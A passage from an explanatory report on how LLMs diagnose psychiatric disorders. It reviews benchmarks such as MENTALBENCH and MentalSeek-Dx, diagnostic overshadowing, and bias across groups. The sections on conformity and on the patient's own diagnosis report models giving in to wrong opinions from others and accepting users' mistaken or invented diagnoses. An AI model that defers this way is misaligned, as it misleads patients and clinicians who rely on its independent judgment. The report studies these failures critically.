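*MENTALBENCH* (2026), a benchmark published in February, tests whether LLMs can apply rules like these. Its developers worked with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist to turn the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a knowledge graph, which links each disorder to its symptoms, minimum durations and exclusions. The graph also includes 87 rules for telling one disorder from another. Software drew symptom profiles from the graph, and three LLMs wrote them up as 24,750 cases.

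Each case comes with four possible diagnoses. For the two types of case built around a pair of similar disorders, the model is asked to choose one or more. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every right diagnosis and no wrong one. The table compares GPT-5.1 with Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Type of case | Cases | What the model reads | Right answer | GPT-5.1 | Qwen 3 8B |
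|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chart | 1,725 | A clinical summary that meets all the criteria | One disorder | 94% | 90% |
| Patient's account | 3,450 | An informal first-person account with some symptoms missing | One disorder | 90% | 78% |
| Undecided pair | 6,525 | An account that fits two disorders, without the fact that separates them | Both disorders | 22% | 55% |
| Decidable pair | 13,050 | A similar account that includes the separating fact | One disorder | 70% | 3% |

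The two models are almost equally accurate on complete charts, but the small model loses more accuracy when the patient's own words replace the chart. The same pattern holds across the benchmark. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by 3.7 points for larger ones.

The two models differ far more on the pairs, where GPT-5.1 was right in 54% of cases and Qwen 3 8B in only 20%. A program that always named both disorders in a pair would be right in all 6,525 undecided cases and wrong in all the others, or 33% overall. A program that always named one of the two at random would also be right about 33% of the time. Qwen 3 8B therefore did worse than either of these simple strategies would have.

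### Naming too many disorders or too few

Qwen 3 8B's usual mistake is to add a disorder that the evidence rules out. It might answer "major depression or bipolar I disorder" for Ms C although, according to the account, she has never had a manic episode. Other open-weight models do the same. Qwen 3 235B, a much larger model from the same family, named the right disorder in 96% of the decidable cases, but in 67% it also named at least one wrong disorder, so its whole answer was right in only 29%.

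GPT-5.1 more often makes the opposite mistake, settling on one disorder when the account leaves two possible. If nobody has asked Ms C about mania, the correct answer is that both diagnoses remain open, and GPT-5.1 gave both in only 22% of such cases. This mistake is probably more dangerous in a clinic. An answer with two diagnoses gives the doctor a reason to ask another question, while a confident answer of major depression may lead a tired doctor straight to a prescription. GPT-5.1 also made the other mistake, adding a wrong diagnosis in about 24% of the decidable cases. It named the right disorder in 94% of them but gave exactly the right answer in 70%.

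The benchmark's developers also varied the instructions for the decidable cases. All the models did well when told to choose only one answer, but accuracy fell sharply when they were told to choose one or more diagnoses, or all that applied. The models could usually pick which of two disorders fitted better, but they couldn't determine whether the evidence was strong enough to rule out the other.

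Telling a model how many answers to give can't solve the problem for real patients, because a doctor doesn't know in advance whether the patient has one disorder or two, or whether the evidence can settle the matter. A more realistic way to stop an LLM from adding disorders is to make it work through the diagnostic manual's exclusions one at a time, as in a decision tree.

### Which disorders the models confuse

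In the decidable cases, models often confused major depression with adjustment disorder or bipolar disorder. They seldom identified persistent depressive disorder, which differs from major depression mainly in lasting at least two years. They also mixed up schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar I disorder with psychotic features.

*MENTALBENCH* attributes some of this to the neglect of schizoaffective disorder in earlier research. Another benchmark, *MHGraphBench* (2026), suggests that the models also know less about the disorder. It asked 15 LLMs factual questions about mental health. On average, they correctly answered 55% of the questions about unipolar depression, 49% of those about bipolar disorder and 40% of those about schizoaffective disorder. No model got more than half of the schizoaffective questions right.

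Ozgun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy*, found similar confusions in simulated conversations. One LLM agent played a therapist and asked the 23 questions of a DSM-5 screening questionnaire. Another played a client with one of ten disorders, and a third retrieved passages from the DSM and made a diagnosis. The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with each of four LLMs. Their confusion matrices, tables that set each client's true disorder against the model's answer, show four regular errors:

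- Adjustment disorder became depression.
- Bipolar disorder and depression replaced each other.
- Social anxiety disorder became general anxiety.
- Substance abuse became depression.

The F1 score for adjustment disorder was below 3% for three of the four models and 40% for the best, Qwen-QWQ. For PTSD, all four scored between 88% and 99%.

The questionnaire probably caused many of these errors. Its questions are about how much each problem has bothered the person in the past two weeks, so, like the PHQ-9, it would miss a past manic episode. Adjustment disorder is distress that follows a stressful event and doesn't meet the criteria for another disorder, but the questionnaire has no question about recent events. Ozgun and colleagues also attribute the errors to the lack of detail about context and time. The same LLM played all three parts, though, so some errors may come from how it played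 the client. If the client agent portrays adjustment disorder as severe depression, "depression" is a reasonable reading of the conversation.

Ozgun and colleagues present an explanation by Qwen-QWQ as ideal because it cites the DSM criteria step by step, but the explanation misapplies a duration requirement. It diagnoses schizophreniform disorder, which requires at least a month of symptoms, in a client who had heard voices for three weeks.

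### Errors in the answer key

Some of MentalBench's cases don't meet the DSM criteria for the disorder given in its answer key. The paper's representative examples include four first-person accounts labelled as schizophrenia, all describing an illness of about two months, but the DSM requires six months of continuous signs. A two-month illness with these symptoms would usually be diagnosed as schizophreniform disorder, which isn't one of the benchmark's 23 disorders. The sample profile for a patient's account of major depression has four of the nine symptoms, one fewer than the DSM requires. The developers left symptoms out on purpose to imitate incomplete accounts, and a model can still find the best of four options by elimination. But these cases test whether a model can find the closest match, and a model that applied the criteria strictly would reject the official answer.

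The undecided pairs have a more serious problem. In two of the paper's three printed examples, little or nothing supports the second diagnosis. The paper gives schizophrenia and PTSD as the right answer for one, but the man describes no traumatic event. He believes a colleague is sending him signs of love, and he feels insects under his skin. For the other, the right answer is generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The patient worries about the restaurant, bills and ageing parents, but reports no compulsions and explains that no single thought sticks. A model that named only generalised anxiety disorder would get no credit, although most clinicians would probably agree with it.

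The instruction is also ambiguous. "Choose one or more answers" could mean choosing the disorders that remain possible or the disorders the patient has. The same person can't have both major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, so a model that read the instruction the second way would be correct to choose only one. In its error analysis, the paper describes the missing answers as missed comorbidities, meaning disorders that occur together, which are different from disorders that haven't yet been ruled out.

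The psychiatrist and the psychologist reviewed 220 finished cases and gave the undecided pairs their lowest marks for diagnostic validity, averaging 4.20 and 4.02 out of 5. Three published examples are too few to estimate how many of the 6,525 cases have these faults, but they make GPT-5.1's 22% weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. The decidable pairs are better evidence because the experts rated them higher and each has a single right answer.

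### Newer models

Companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and accuracy in general diagnosis has risen. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which scores LLMs on clinical cases, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct diagnosis 90.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, compared with 66.4% for GPT-4o. These scores aren't specific to psychiatry, and the newer models passed the benchmark's strict test, which requires more than the right diagnosis, in fewer than 30% of cases.

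Newer models would probably do better on MentalBench's decidable pairs, but their performance on the undecided ones is harder to predict because accuracy there has fallen. GPT-4o was right in 48% of the decidable cases and 40% of the undecided ones, compared with 70% and 22% for GPT-5.1, and 75% and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score (63%). Part of the decline may come from the doubtful answer key, since a better model would more often reject a second diagnosis that the account doesn't support. But developers may also have trained their models to give a definite answer, which improves accuracy when the evidence is sufficient but reduces it otherwise.

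### Real hospital records

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 LLMs on 712 real psychiatric records from medical centres. Each record includes the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and test results. Two senior psychiatrists independently assigned each record an ICD-11 diagnosis, and their agreement (kappa) was above 0.8. The models had to choose among 16 broad categories, such as mood disorders, and 76 specific disorders.

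The best general models identified the category of disorder about 80% of the time but the specific disorder only 53–60% of the time. GPT-5.1 got the category right in 81% of records and the specific disorder right in 54%. About 60% of its wrong diagnoses were still in the right category, so most of its mistakes were confusions between related conditions.

The table gives the share of records in which each model named the right disorder. The record counts are calculated from the published percentages. MentalSeek-Dx is a small model that the team trained for this task.

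| Category | Records | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MentalSeek-Dx 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive and related | 40 | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Eating disorders | 35 | 91% | 86% | 97% |
| Mood disorders | 97 | 38% | 40% | 58% |
| Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders | 64 | 41% | 34% | 67% |
| All 16 categories | 712 | 54% | 60% | 70% |

The models did well where a disorder has a distinctive symptom, such as compulsions or binge eating, and badly where the diagnosis depends on the pattern of episodes over time. However, the scoring counts every wrong diagnosis equally. The ICD-11 lists a single depressive episode and recurrent depression as separate disorders, and mistaking one for the other usually matters less than missing bipolar disorder.

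To find out what had gone wrong, the team took 20 wrong answers from each of the 18 models, and 12 psychiatrists reviewed 30 each. The most common types were:

- Wrong inference (25%): the model found the symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion from them.
- Identification failure (22%): the model listed possible diagnoses and the right one wasn't chosen.
- Symptom omission (21%): the model left out important symptoms.

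Typing errors accounted for 7% and refusals to answer for 4%. Nearly half of the mistakes therefore happened during the differential diagnosis, after the model had found symptoms to work with. In one example, a model chose the right category but got the disorder wrong because it overlooked several earlier hospital stays for depression. A clinician or a tool can also make the opposite mistake, called diagnostic overshadowing, by blaming every new symptom on an old diagnosis.

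These percentages are rough. The paper doesn't report a second review of each error, and the sample gave the weakest models as much weight as the best, even though one of the weakest was right about the disorder only 11% of the time. The reviewers also judged the models' written reasoning, which may not show how a model reached its answer.

Sun and colleagues argue that general models link symptom keywords directly to diagnoses, while psychiatrists form several hypotheses and narrow them down. Results from their own model, MentalSeek-Dx, give this some support. A version trained without reasoning steps named the right disorder in 47% of records. Accuracy rose to 64% when they trained the model to choose a category, list candidate disorders and then compare them, and to 70% with further training. But the 15,000 training records came from a hospital too, so the model may also have learned how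 local doctors diagnose and write.

Even these records are easier to classify than the cases clinicians ordinarily see, because the team excluded patients with ambiguous diagnoses or more than one disorder. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation built from 1,193 real psychiatric records, 308 patients (26%) had more than one disorder. A record is also a clinician's summary. A clinician who already suspects schizophrenia will ask about hearing voices and write down the answers, so the record the model reads already reflects that suspicion.

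### Personality disorders in life stories

In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues instead used people's own words, from seven Polish life-story interviews of about an hour each. Three were with people who had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and sense of self. Three were with people who had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves an inflated sense of importance and a need for admiration, and one was with a healthy volunteer. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. Six other psychiatrists and psychotherapists then read the transcripts, and 16 LLM versions read each one three times. Neither the six professionals nor the models received a list of possible answers.

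| | LLMs | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases identified | 98% | 67% |
| "Borderline" diagnoses that were correct | 73% | 100% |
| Narcissistic cases identified | 3.5% | 33% |

The models found almost every borderline patient, but they gave the label about 50 times to people who didn't have the disorder. The clinicians missed a third of the borderline patients but never gave the label wrongly. The models identified a narcissistic patient in only 5 of 144 attempts, and two Gemini models made all five identifications. The clinicians missed two-thirds of the narcissistic cases, so the transcripts were difficult for people too.

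The Gemini Pro models outscored the clinicians in the study, but the sample makes high scores easy to get. Three of the seven cases were borderline, so a program that answered "borderline" every time would have been right in 9 of 21 attempts, which was the weakest model's score. Twelve of the 16 models scored 12 out of 21, which is what a model would score if it got every borderline case and the healthy volunteer right and every narcissistic case wrong.

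Drożdż and colleagues suggest that LLMs avoid calling a first-person narrator a narcissist because the word is an insult and developers train chatbots to be agreeable. The models recognised the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems more often than the clinicians (41% against 22%), which fits this explanation. But the models may instead favour borderline personality disorder because it is the more familiar label, with far more research behind it, or people with narcissistic traits may tell their life stories in ways that hide them. The team didn't test its explanation, but others could by rewriting the stories in the third person and checking whether the models then name narcissistic personality disorder more often.

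The models also expressed more confidence. Clinicians marked 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, while no model ever used that option.

### When the manual's categories overlap

Some of these confusions may come from the DSM-5 rather than the models. The line between major depression and adjustment disorder depends partly on the number of symptoms. After losing a job, a person with five symptoms can have major depression, while a person with four may have an adjustment disorder. The diagnosis may depend on whether a clinician thinks that poor concentration is bad enough to count. Clinicians often disagreed about major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, and when two clinicians disagree, a model cannot agree with both.

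Other disorders overlap because a person can have both. PTSD and major depression share poor sleep, poor concentration and loss of interest, and the DSM allows a person to be diagnosed with both. If the answer key lists only PTSD, marking "PTSD and depression" wrong may penalize a defensible answer.

The objection is strongest for personality disorders. The six clinicians in the Polish study agreed hardly better than chance (kappa 0.11). The ICD-11 has dropped most of the separate types, including narcissistic personality disorder. Clinicians using it instead rate the severity of the problem and describe the person's traits, and the only type label left is an optional one for a borderline pattern. A model that followed the ICD-11 could therefore describe a narcissistic patient well without using the word "narcissistic", and the study's main score would count that as a miss.

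But overlap can't explain all the errors. Every model in MentalBench used the same categories and cases, yet accuracy on the decidable pairs ranged from 3% to 78%. A fault in the manual would have affected all of them. In the Polish study, clinicians and models read the same transcripts, and only the models gave the borderline label to people who didn't have the disorder. In the hospital records, two psychiatrists agreed closely on diagnoses that the best general model got wrong 40% of the time. This last comparison somewhat favors the psychiatrists, because they knew the local conventions and the team had removed the cases that psychiatrists found ambiguous.

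The objection is also stronger for some pairs than for others. If an account states that Ms C had ten days of mania, a diagnosis of major depressive disorder is wrong, regardless of any overlap in symptoms. If she has four clear symptoms and a partial fifth after a divorce, a disagreement between a model and a psychiatrist is weak evidence that either is wrong. A useful benchmark would report these two kinds of case separately and give the same cases to psychiatrists. MentalBench's two experts only rated the cases, so nobody knows what score a good clinician would get.

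### What synthetic cases can show

Synthetic cases let researchers change one fact, such as a past manic episode, and check whether the diagnosis changes with it, which they can't do with a real patient. Researchers can also produce many cases of schizoaffective disorder, which is rare, without exposing anyone's medical records. If a model diagnoses bipolar disorder in a synthetic case that rules out past mania, it will probably make the same mistake with a real history.

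Good results on synthetic cases are much weaker evidence. MentalBench instructed the LLMs that wrote the patients' accounts to include every symptom in the profile and say how long the illness had lasted, in about 150 to 200 words. Real patients leave out symptoms that embarrass them, get dates wrong and go off topic. In the real interviews that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the best LLM barely beat a program that never diagnosed depression, although that study set a different task and used older models than GPT-5.1.

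Synthetic patients may also be too typical. An LLM that writes a case of schizophrenia draws on the same kinds of text as the LLM that diagnoses it, so both may have the same stereotype of the disorder. The benchmark's developers found that models didn't score higher on cases written by their own family of models, but this doesn't rule out a stereotype that all LLMs share.

The most important difference is that someone has already chosen what information a written case contains, and in the decidable cases that includes the fact that settles the diagnosis. With Ms C, a clinician has to think to ask about mania, ask in words she recognises, and perhaps ask her sister as well. Two 2026 benchmarks, *Ask Before You Diagnose* and *DIPSY*, have started to test how LLMs gather information before they diagnose.

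## Explaining every symptom by one known fact

The models in *MENTALBENCH* confused depression with bipolar disorder, two conditions that look alike. Another kind of error starts with a fact about the patient. If a record opens with "schizophrenia" or "victim of assault", that fact can seem to explain whatever the patient reports next, and nobody looks for another cause. Clinicians call this diagnostic overshadowing, which Hallyburton (2022) defines in *Diagnostic overshadowing* as attributing the symptoms of one illness to an already diagnosed one.

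The psychologist Steven Reiss and two colleagues introduced the term in 1982, in research on people with intellectual disabilities. They had noticed that clinicians tended to attribute signs of mental illness to the disability. If a man with an intellectual disability stopped eating and talking, for example, his doctors might see this as part of his disability and miss a depression. About 25 years later, researchers began to use the term for cases where doctors blame physical symptoms on a mental illness, and then for cases where one mental disorder hides another. Hallyburton links it to anchoring (keeping to a first impression despite new information) and premature closure (ending the investigation as soon as one diagnosis seems to fit).

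Ms C has either depression or bipolar disorder, and her doctor knows which further fact to ask for to decide between them. A doctor who has attributed every symptom to schizophrenia has no reason to ask for more information, because they aren't comparing diagnoses.

### Two patients with a misleading history

Mrs D, an invented patient, is 71 and has had schizophrenia for 40 years. Her son finds her agitated and talking to people who aren't there. An intake chatbot takes his account, finds the diagnosis in her record and reports a probable relapse. A busy doctor may accept this because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. But Mrs D also has a fever, and her confusion comes and goes. She recognized her son in the morning but not in the afternoon. These signs suggest delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness, which in her case is caused by a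 urinary infection. A higher dose of her antipsychotic would leave the infection untreated.

Clinicians make this mistake even without software. Hallyburton cites a review of 231 admissions to the psychiatric unit of a rural US trauma centre, which found that staff had wrongly placed patients with delirium there. In *Although I'm mentally ill* (2026), people with mental illness describe not being taken seriously and having to push for a proper examination. People with mental illness die about ten years earlier than others on average, mostly from heart disease and cancer. Overshadowing may contribute, though smoking, poor access to care and the side effects of medicines also do.

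Mr E, also invented, has checked his locks and stove for three hours a day since he was 19. When he was 30, a colleague sexually assaulted him on a business trip. A year later he seeks help for the checking. A clinician or chatbot that learns of the assault may interpret the checking as a search for safety and diagnose PTSD, but the checking began 11 years before the assault. He has OCD. The standard treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which he would leave the house without checking and wait for the anxiety to fade. Therapy focused on the assault might help him in other ways, but it would probably not stop the checking.

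### Trauma that came after the symptoms

Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) tested cases like Mr E's in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*. They reused data from an earlier experiment with 232 mental-health professionals, who had an average of 15 years' experience. Each professional read two short descriptions, one of a person with OCD and one of a person with a substance use disorder. One of the two people had also been through a trauma, either a serious car crash or a sexual assault by a coworker. The descriptions stated that the trauma happened after the symptoms began, and they contained too little information to justify a PTSD diagnosis.

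The professionals rated how likely each of six diagnoses was, from 1 to 7, and then chose one as the main diagnosis. They did the same for treatments. In January 2025 the researchers gave the same task to Llama 3.0, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet, all since superseded. The table shows the diagnoses they chose:

| Description | Professionals: correct | Models: correct | Professionals: PTSD | Models: PTSD |
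|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCD, car crash | 64% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| OCD, sexual assault | 46% | 91% | 42% | 9% |
| Substance use, car crash | 93% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Substance use, sexual assault | 84% | 99% | 16% | 1% |

When the person with OCD had been sexually assaulted, the professionals chose PTSD almost as often as OCD. Llama was the only model that made mistakes, including choosing PTSD in 15 of its 40 answers about this person.

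The models' ratings were less reassuring. When the case included no trauma, they rated PTSD between 1.0 and 1.5 out of 7. Average ratings rose to between 3.3 and 5.6 after the car crash, depending on the model and the case, and to between 5.1 and 6.2 after the assault. These ratings were about as high as the professionals'. For the person with OCD who had been assaulted, the models averaged 5.65 and the professionals 5.78.

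Wislocki and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations. For one model rating and one professional rating drawn at random, the correlation is the probability that the model's is higher minus the probability that the professional's is higher. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the model's is always higher. By convention, 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. When the person with OCD had been through a trauma, the models rated OCD higher than the professionals did, with correlations of 0.53 after the crash and 0.43 after the assault. The differences in PTSD ratings were much smaller (0.13 to 0.25), and only one was significant at the study's strict threshold.

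The study counts both a lower rating for the correct diagnosis and a higher rating for PTSD as overshadowing. Only a lower rating for the correct diagnosis means that the trauma is hiding the real disorder, and the models rarely gave one. They kept OCD close to 7 and raised their rating for PTSD. Some increase for PTSD is correct, because the diagnosis requires a traumatic event and so becomes possible only after the assault. But a rating of 6 is too high for someone whose description doesn't support the diagnosis, since most people who go through a trauma never develop PTSD.

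The comparison with professionals is also less solid than it looks, because the 160 answers behind each of the models' percentages came from only four models. Each model answered two versions of a description, one about a man and one about a woman, 20 times per version. The task was also easier than a real consultation, because the models were given a list of diagnoses to choose from and the information that the symptoms came first. In practice, Mr E might start with the assault and never mention when the checking began.

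### Physical symptoms and a psychiatric history

Published tests of LLMs on Mrs D's problem are much harder to find. A direct test would give the model two descriptions of the same fever and confusion, one with schizophrenia in the record and one without, and compare its recommendations. Other studies suggest how an LLM might go wrong.

The models in the Korean cancer interviews seem to have leaned towards psychiatric explanations, since whenever the models confused physical and psychiatric symptoms, the error made patients look more distressed. But their task was to rate distress, which may have made them more likely to find it.

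The order of information may matter as well. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested LLMs on emergency triage, where a nurse rates how urgently each patient needs care. The models rated urgency at five points in the nurse's conversation with the patient, and evidence that came after the opening complaint did not make them more accurate. If Mrs D's son opens with "she has schizophrenia and she's hearing voices again", his later mention of a fever might not change the rating. Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the opening complaint already contained most of the useful information.

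LLMs are also weaker at listing possible diagnoses than at choosing a final one, according to a *JAMA Network Open* study reported in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Overshadowing is a failure to list alternatives, so a model that scores well on final diagnoses could still be prone to it. None of these studies compared patients with and without a psychiatric history, so they can't show how often LLMs blame that history for physical symptoms.

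### Five psychiatrists who give the wrong answer

Other people's opinions can also stop the search. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer, and many volunteers agreed with the actors. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, published in *BMC Psychiatry* in 2025, adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. The model had to pick the circle most similar to a target, identify a tumour in a brain scan, and decide whether a child's drawing of a house indicated depression, ADHD or typical development. It answered each question either alone, after a mix of right and wrong answers from other people, or after five wrong ones. The table shows how many of its ten answers were correct:

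| Task | Alone | After mixed answers | After five wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Brain scan | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Child's drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o conforms more as a diagnosis becomes more uncertain, but although the drawings do stand out, the circles and scans hardly support a trend. After five wrong answers, their results differed by a single answer, and after mixed answers GPT-4o did better on the scans than on the supposedly more certain circles. Ordinary participants gave the answers for the circles, doctors for the scans and psychiatrists for the drawings, so GPT-4o may have been responding to their authority.

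A drawing of a house is also a poor test of psychiatric diagnosis. An ADHD diagnosis requires symptoms that began in childhood and occur in more than one setting, which no drawing can establish. With evidence this weak, agreeing with five psychiatrists is reasonable. GPT-4o's errors are harder to excuse when the psychiatrists disagreed, because some of them gave the right answer and it was still wrong every time.

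Medical records can create a similar false agreement. If five clinicians have written "anxiety" in a patient's notes, the last four may have copied the first instead of making their own assessment, and an LLM that reads the notes usually can't tell.

### The patient's own diagnosis

In a private conversation with a chatbot, the opinion is usually the user's. Someone who asks "Why does my ADHD make me so tired?" has already supplied a diagnosis, and a direct answer accepts it. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of such questions, distinguishes this from social pressure because the model is reasoning from a false assumption in the question. A chatbot may also change a correct answer after the user objects, so *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measures the two situations separately.

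In both cases the reply can look like independent confirmation when it mostly repeats the user's belief. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan call this a "one-person echo chamber" in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026).

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used 1,273 cases from US medical licensing exams to measure the effect of a patient's mistaken belief. An LLM played the patient in a three-round consultation, either describing the case neutrally or playing someone who believed in a wrong diagnosis. The mistaken patient emphasised whatever supported that diagnosis but still included the facts against it. Six older models then chose from four answers.

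All six models did worse with the mistaken patient. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the level of guessing. These falls are better evidence of the patient's influence than the share of errors that matched the patient's belief. That share ranged from 47% to 81% across the models, and Zuo and colleagues compare it with the 33% expected by chance. But they had the patient believe the most plausible wrong answer, which would probably have accounted for more than a third of the errors anyway.

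Another of their results suggests that a mistaken patient affects the conversation as well as the final answer. The researchers gave the weaker models' finished conversations to a stronger reasoning model, o1-mini, and asked it for the diagnosis. With mistaken patients, o1-mini was right in 64% to 76% of cases, compared with 85% when it questioned the patients itself. With neutral patients, the gap was only 2 to 9 percentage points. The weaker models may have asked worse questions, or their replies may have reinforced the patient's error and misled o1-mini.

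Newer models are better at resisting a patient's wrong diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases, with a simulated patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models ended up ranking the patient's diagnosis as most likely in 23.2% of conversations. When that diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one, the average was 32.1%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude at the time. When patients insisted on a disease the researchers had made up, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, accepted it in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

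Models that rejected the patient's diagnosis sometimes still dropped the correct one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations where the patient stated a plausible wrong belief, usually to one the patient had not mentioned. On the exam cases, it and Claude Sonnet 5 each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. When the patient only expressed doubt, without suggesting an alternative, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Much of the effect therefore comes from the patient contradicting the model, whatever the patient believes.

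The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors. The models adopted this patient's diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations. Developers could train models to resist such claims, but people whose doctors really have overlooked a physical illness make the same complaint, and a chatbot trained to dismiss it would repeat those doctors' mistake. A chatbot would do better to ask which symptoms the doctors have not investigated, without accepting or rejecting the diagnosis.

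Both studies covered general medicine. The closest evidence for psychiatry is Qin and colleagues' test of conversations about ADHD, in which chatbots became more likely to express unsupported certainty as the user's confidence grew. The effect could be stronger in psychiatry, where there is usually no blood test or scan to check the user's opinion against, but these studies didn't compare the two fields.

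### When history is good evidence

A tool could avoid overshadowing by ignoring the patient's history, but it would then make the opposite mistake, like the LLM in Sun and colleagues' study that overlooked earlier hospital stays.

Some invented numbers show how history should count. Suppose 100 people with schizophrenia, all about Mrs D's age, suddenly become agitated and start hallucinating:

| | Relapse | Delirium | Total |
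|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, and confusion that comes and goes | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Only one of these signs, or neither | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Before anyone examines Mrs D, a relapse is the best guess, with a probability of 80%. Once somebody takes her temperature and asks her son about the day, delirium becomes the better explanation, at 12 in 16, or 75%. The calculation still takes her schizophrenia into account; without it, delirium would be even more likely. Overshadowing means keeping the probability of relapse at 80% because nobody checked, or because the fever seemed unimportant in someone with schizophrenia.

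In the second row, 8 of the 84 people without both signs have delirium, or about 10%. A doctor might reasonably stop investigating at 10% if delirium were harmless, but its cause can be fatal and tests for an infection are inexpensive. How long to keep looking depends on how much harm a missed condition could do as well as on how likely it is.

In practice, a few questions help to separate reasonable use of history from overshadowing:

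- **Did the symptom start before the event that supposedly caused it?** Mr E's checking did, so the assault can't be its original cause.
- **Does this episode resemble earlier ones?** If Mrs D's relapses have always built up over several weeks, a change overnight is suspicious.
- **Does the history leave anything unexplained?** Schizophrenia doesn't normally cause a fever.
- **Would a patient without this history get a test?** If so, a patient with it should get one too.

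*Initial physical health assessment for psychosis in Australia and New Zealand* (2026) recommends that clinicians reconsider physical causes in people with established psychosis if symptoms don't respond to treatment, physical health worsens, new problems appear (especially neurological ones), thinking declines, or movement side effects are stronger than expected.

In *General practitioners' experiences of providing somatic care*, a study of care for people with severe mental illness, GPs said that avoiding overshadowing took them extra time during and after the consultation, and one stressed the need for a physical examination. A chatbot can't examine Mrs D, but it can ask her son whether she feels hot and tell the clinic that nobody has taken her temperature. Adding schizophrenia to her record should raise the chatbot's estimate of the chance of a relapse, but it should recommend a check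 for infection with or without that diagnosis.

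## The same behaviour read differently across groups

Some errors depend on who the patient is. A tool might flag too many Black patients, or miss depression in men. People usually call any such result bias, but at least three different faults can cause it, and each has its own test:

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The sign means something different in the group | Frequent use of "I" goes with depression in one group but not in another | Give people in both groups the same structured interview, then measure how closely the sign goes with the illness in each |
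| The model had too few examples from the group | A voice model learns from 130 native English speakers and 5 other people | Retrain the model with more people from the group and see whether its errors fall |
| The model responds to the patient's stated identity | The diagnosis changes when "Greg" becomes "Jamal" and nothing else does | Give the model the same case under several identities, and compare the changes with those that occur when it answers an identical prompt twice |

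Telling these causes apart matters because they have different remedies. More data will help if the model has too little about a group, but not if the sign carries no information about the illness in that group. A model with plenty of data about a group may still respond to a person's name, because the data can contain stereotypes about the group.

### Depression and the word "I"

Many studies have found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often than others. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this holds for both Black and White Americans. Its 868 participants were Facebook users, half Black and half White, with the two groups matched on age and gender. All shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9.

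More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among the White participants but not among the Black participants. Of the 23 groups of negative words associated with depression in the whole sample, five were associated with it only in White participants, including words about worthlessness and not belonging.

The Black participants used "I" more often, whether or not they were depressed. A model that had learned from White users to treat frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression would therefore tend to overestimate depression in Black users who were well, and this sign would not help it identify those who were depressed.

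Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts, using similar amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores for people who were not in the training data:

| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

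A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, which is modest, and one of 0.13 accounts for less than 2%. Training on Black participants' posts made no difference, which suggests that the shortage of such posts in training data is not the only problem. The model trained on those posts even did better on White participants than on Black participants. A second type of model, built on the language model BERT, showed the same pattern.

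This is evidence that the signs themselves differ, but it isn't conclusive. About 430 people per group is a small training set, and a weaker signal takes more data to learn. Rai told Penn Today that the models may need more data from Black users than from White users, or that perceived stigma may keep Black users from showing depression in their posts. The PHQ-9 is also only a proxy for depression. If it were less accurate in one group, that group's correlations would be weaker even if its members wrote about depression the same way as the other group.

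Rai and colleagues used word counts and models that are now old. LLMs rely on far more than pronouns, so LLM results may differ. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of 555 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini classified PTSD correctly in 80% of both White and non-White participants, and its accuracy for depression differed by only four percentage points between the two groups. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy for anxiety disorders differed by 13 points. These figures are more encouraging than the Facebook results, but accuracy figures give little information about who is misclassified.

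### Dialect, second languages and idioms

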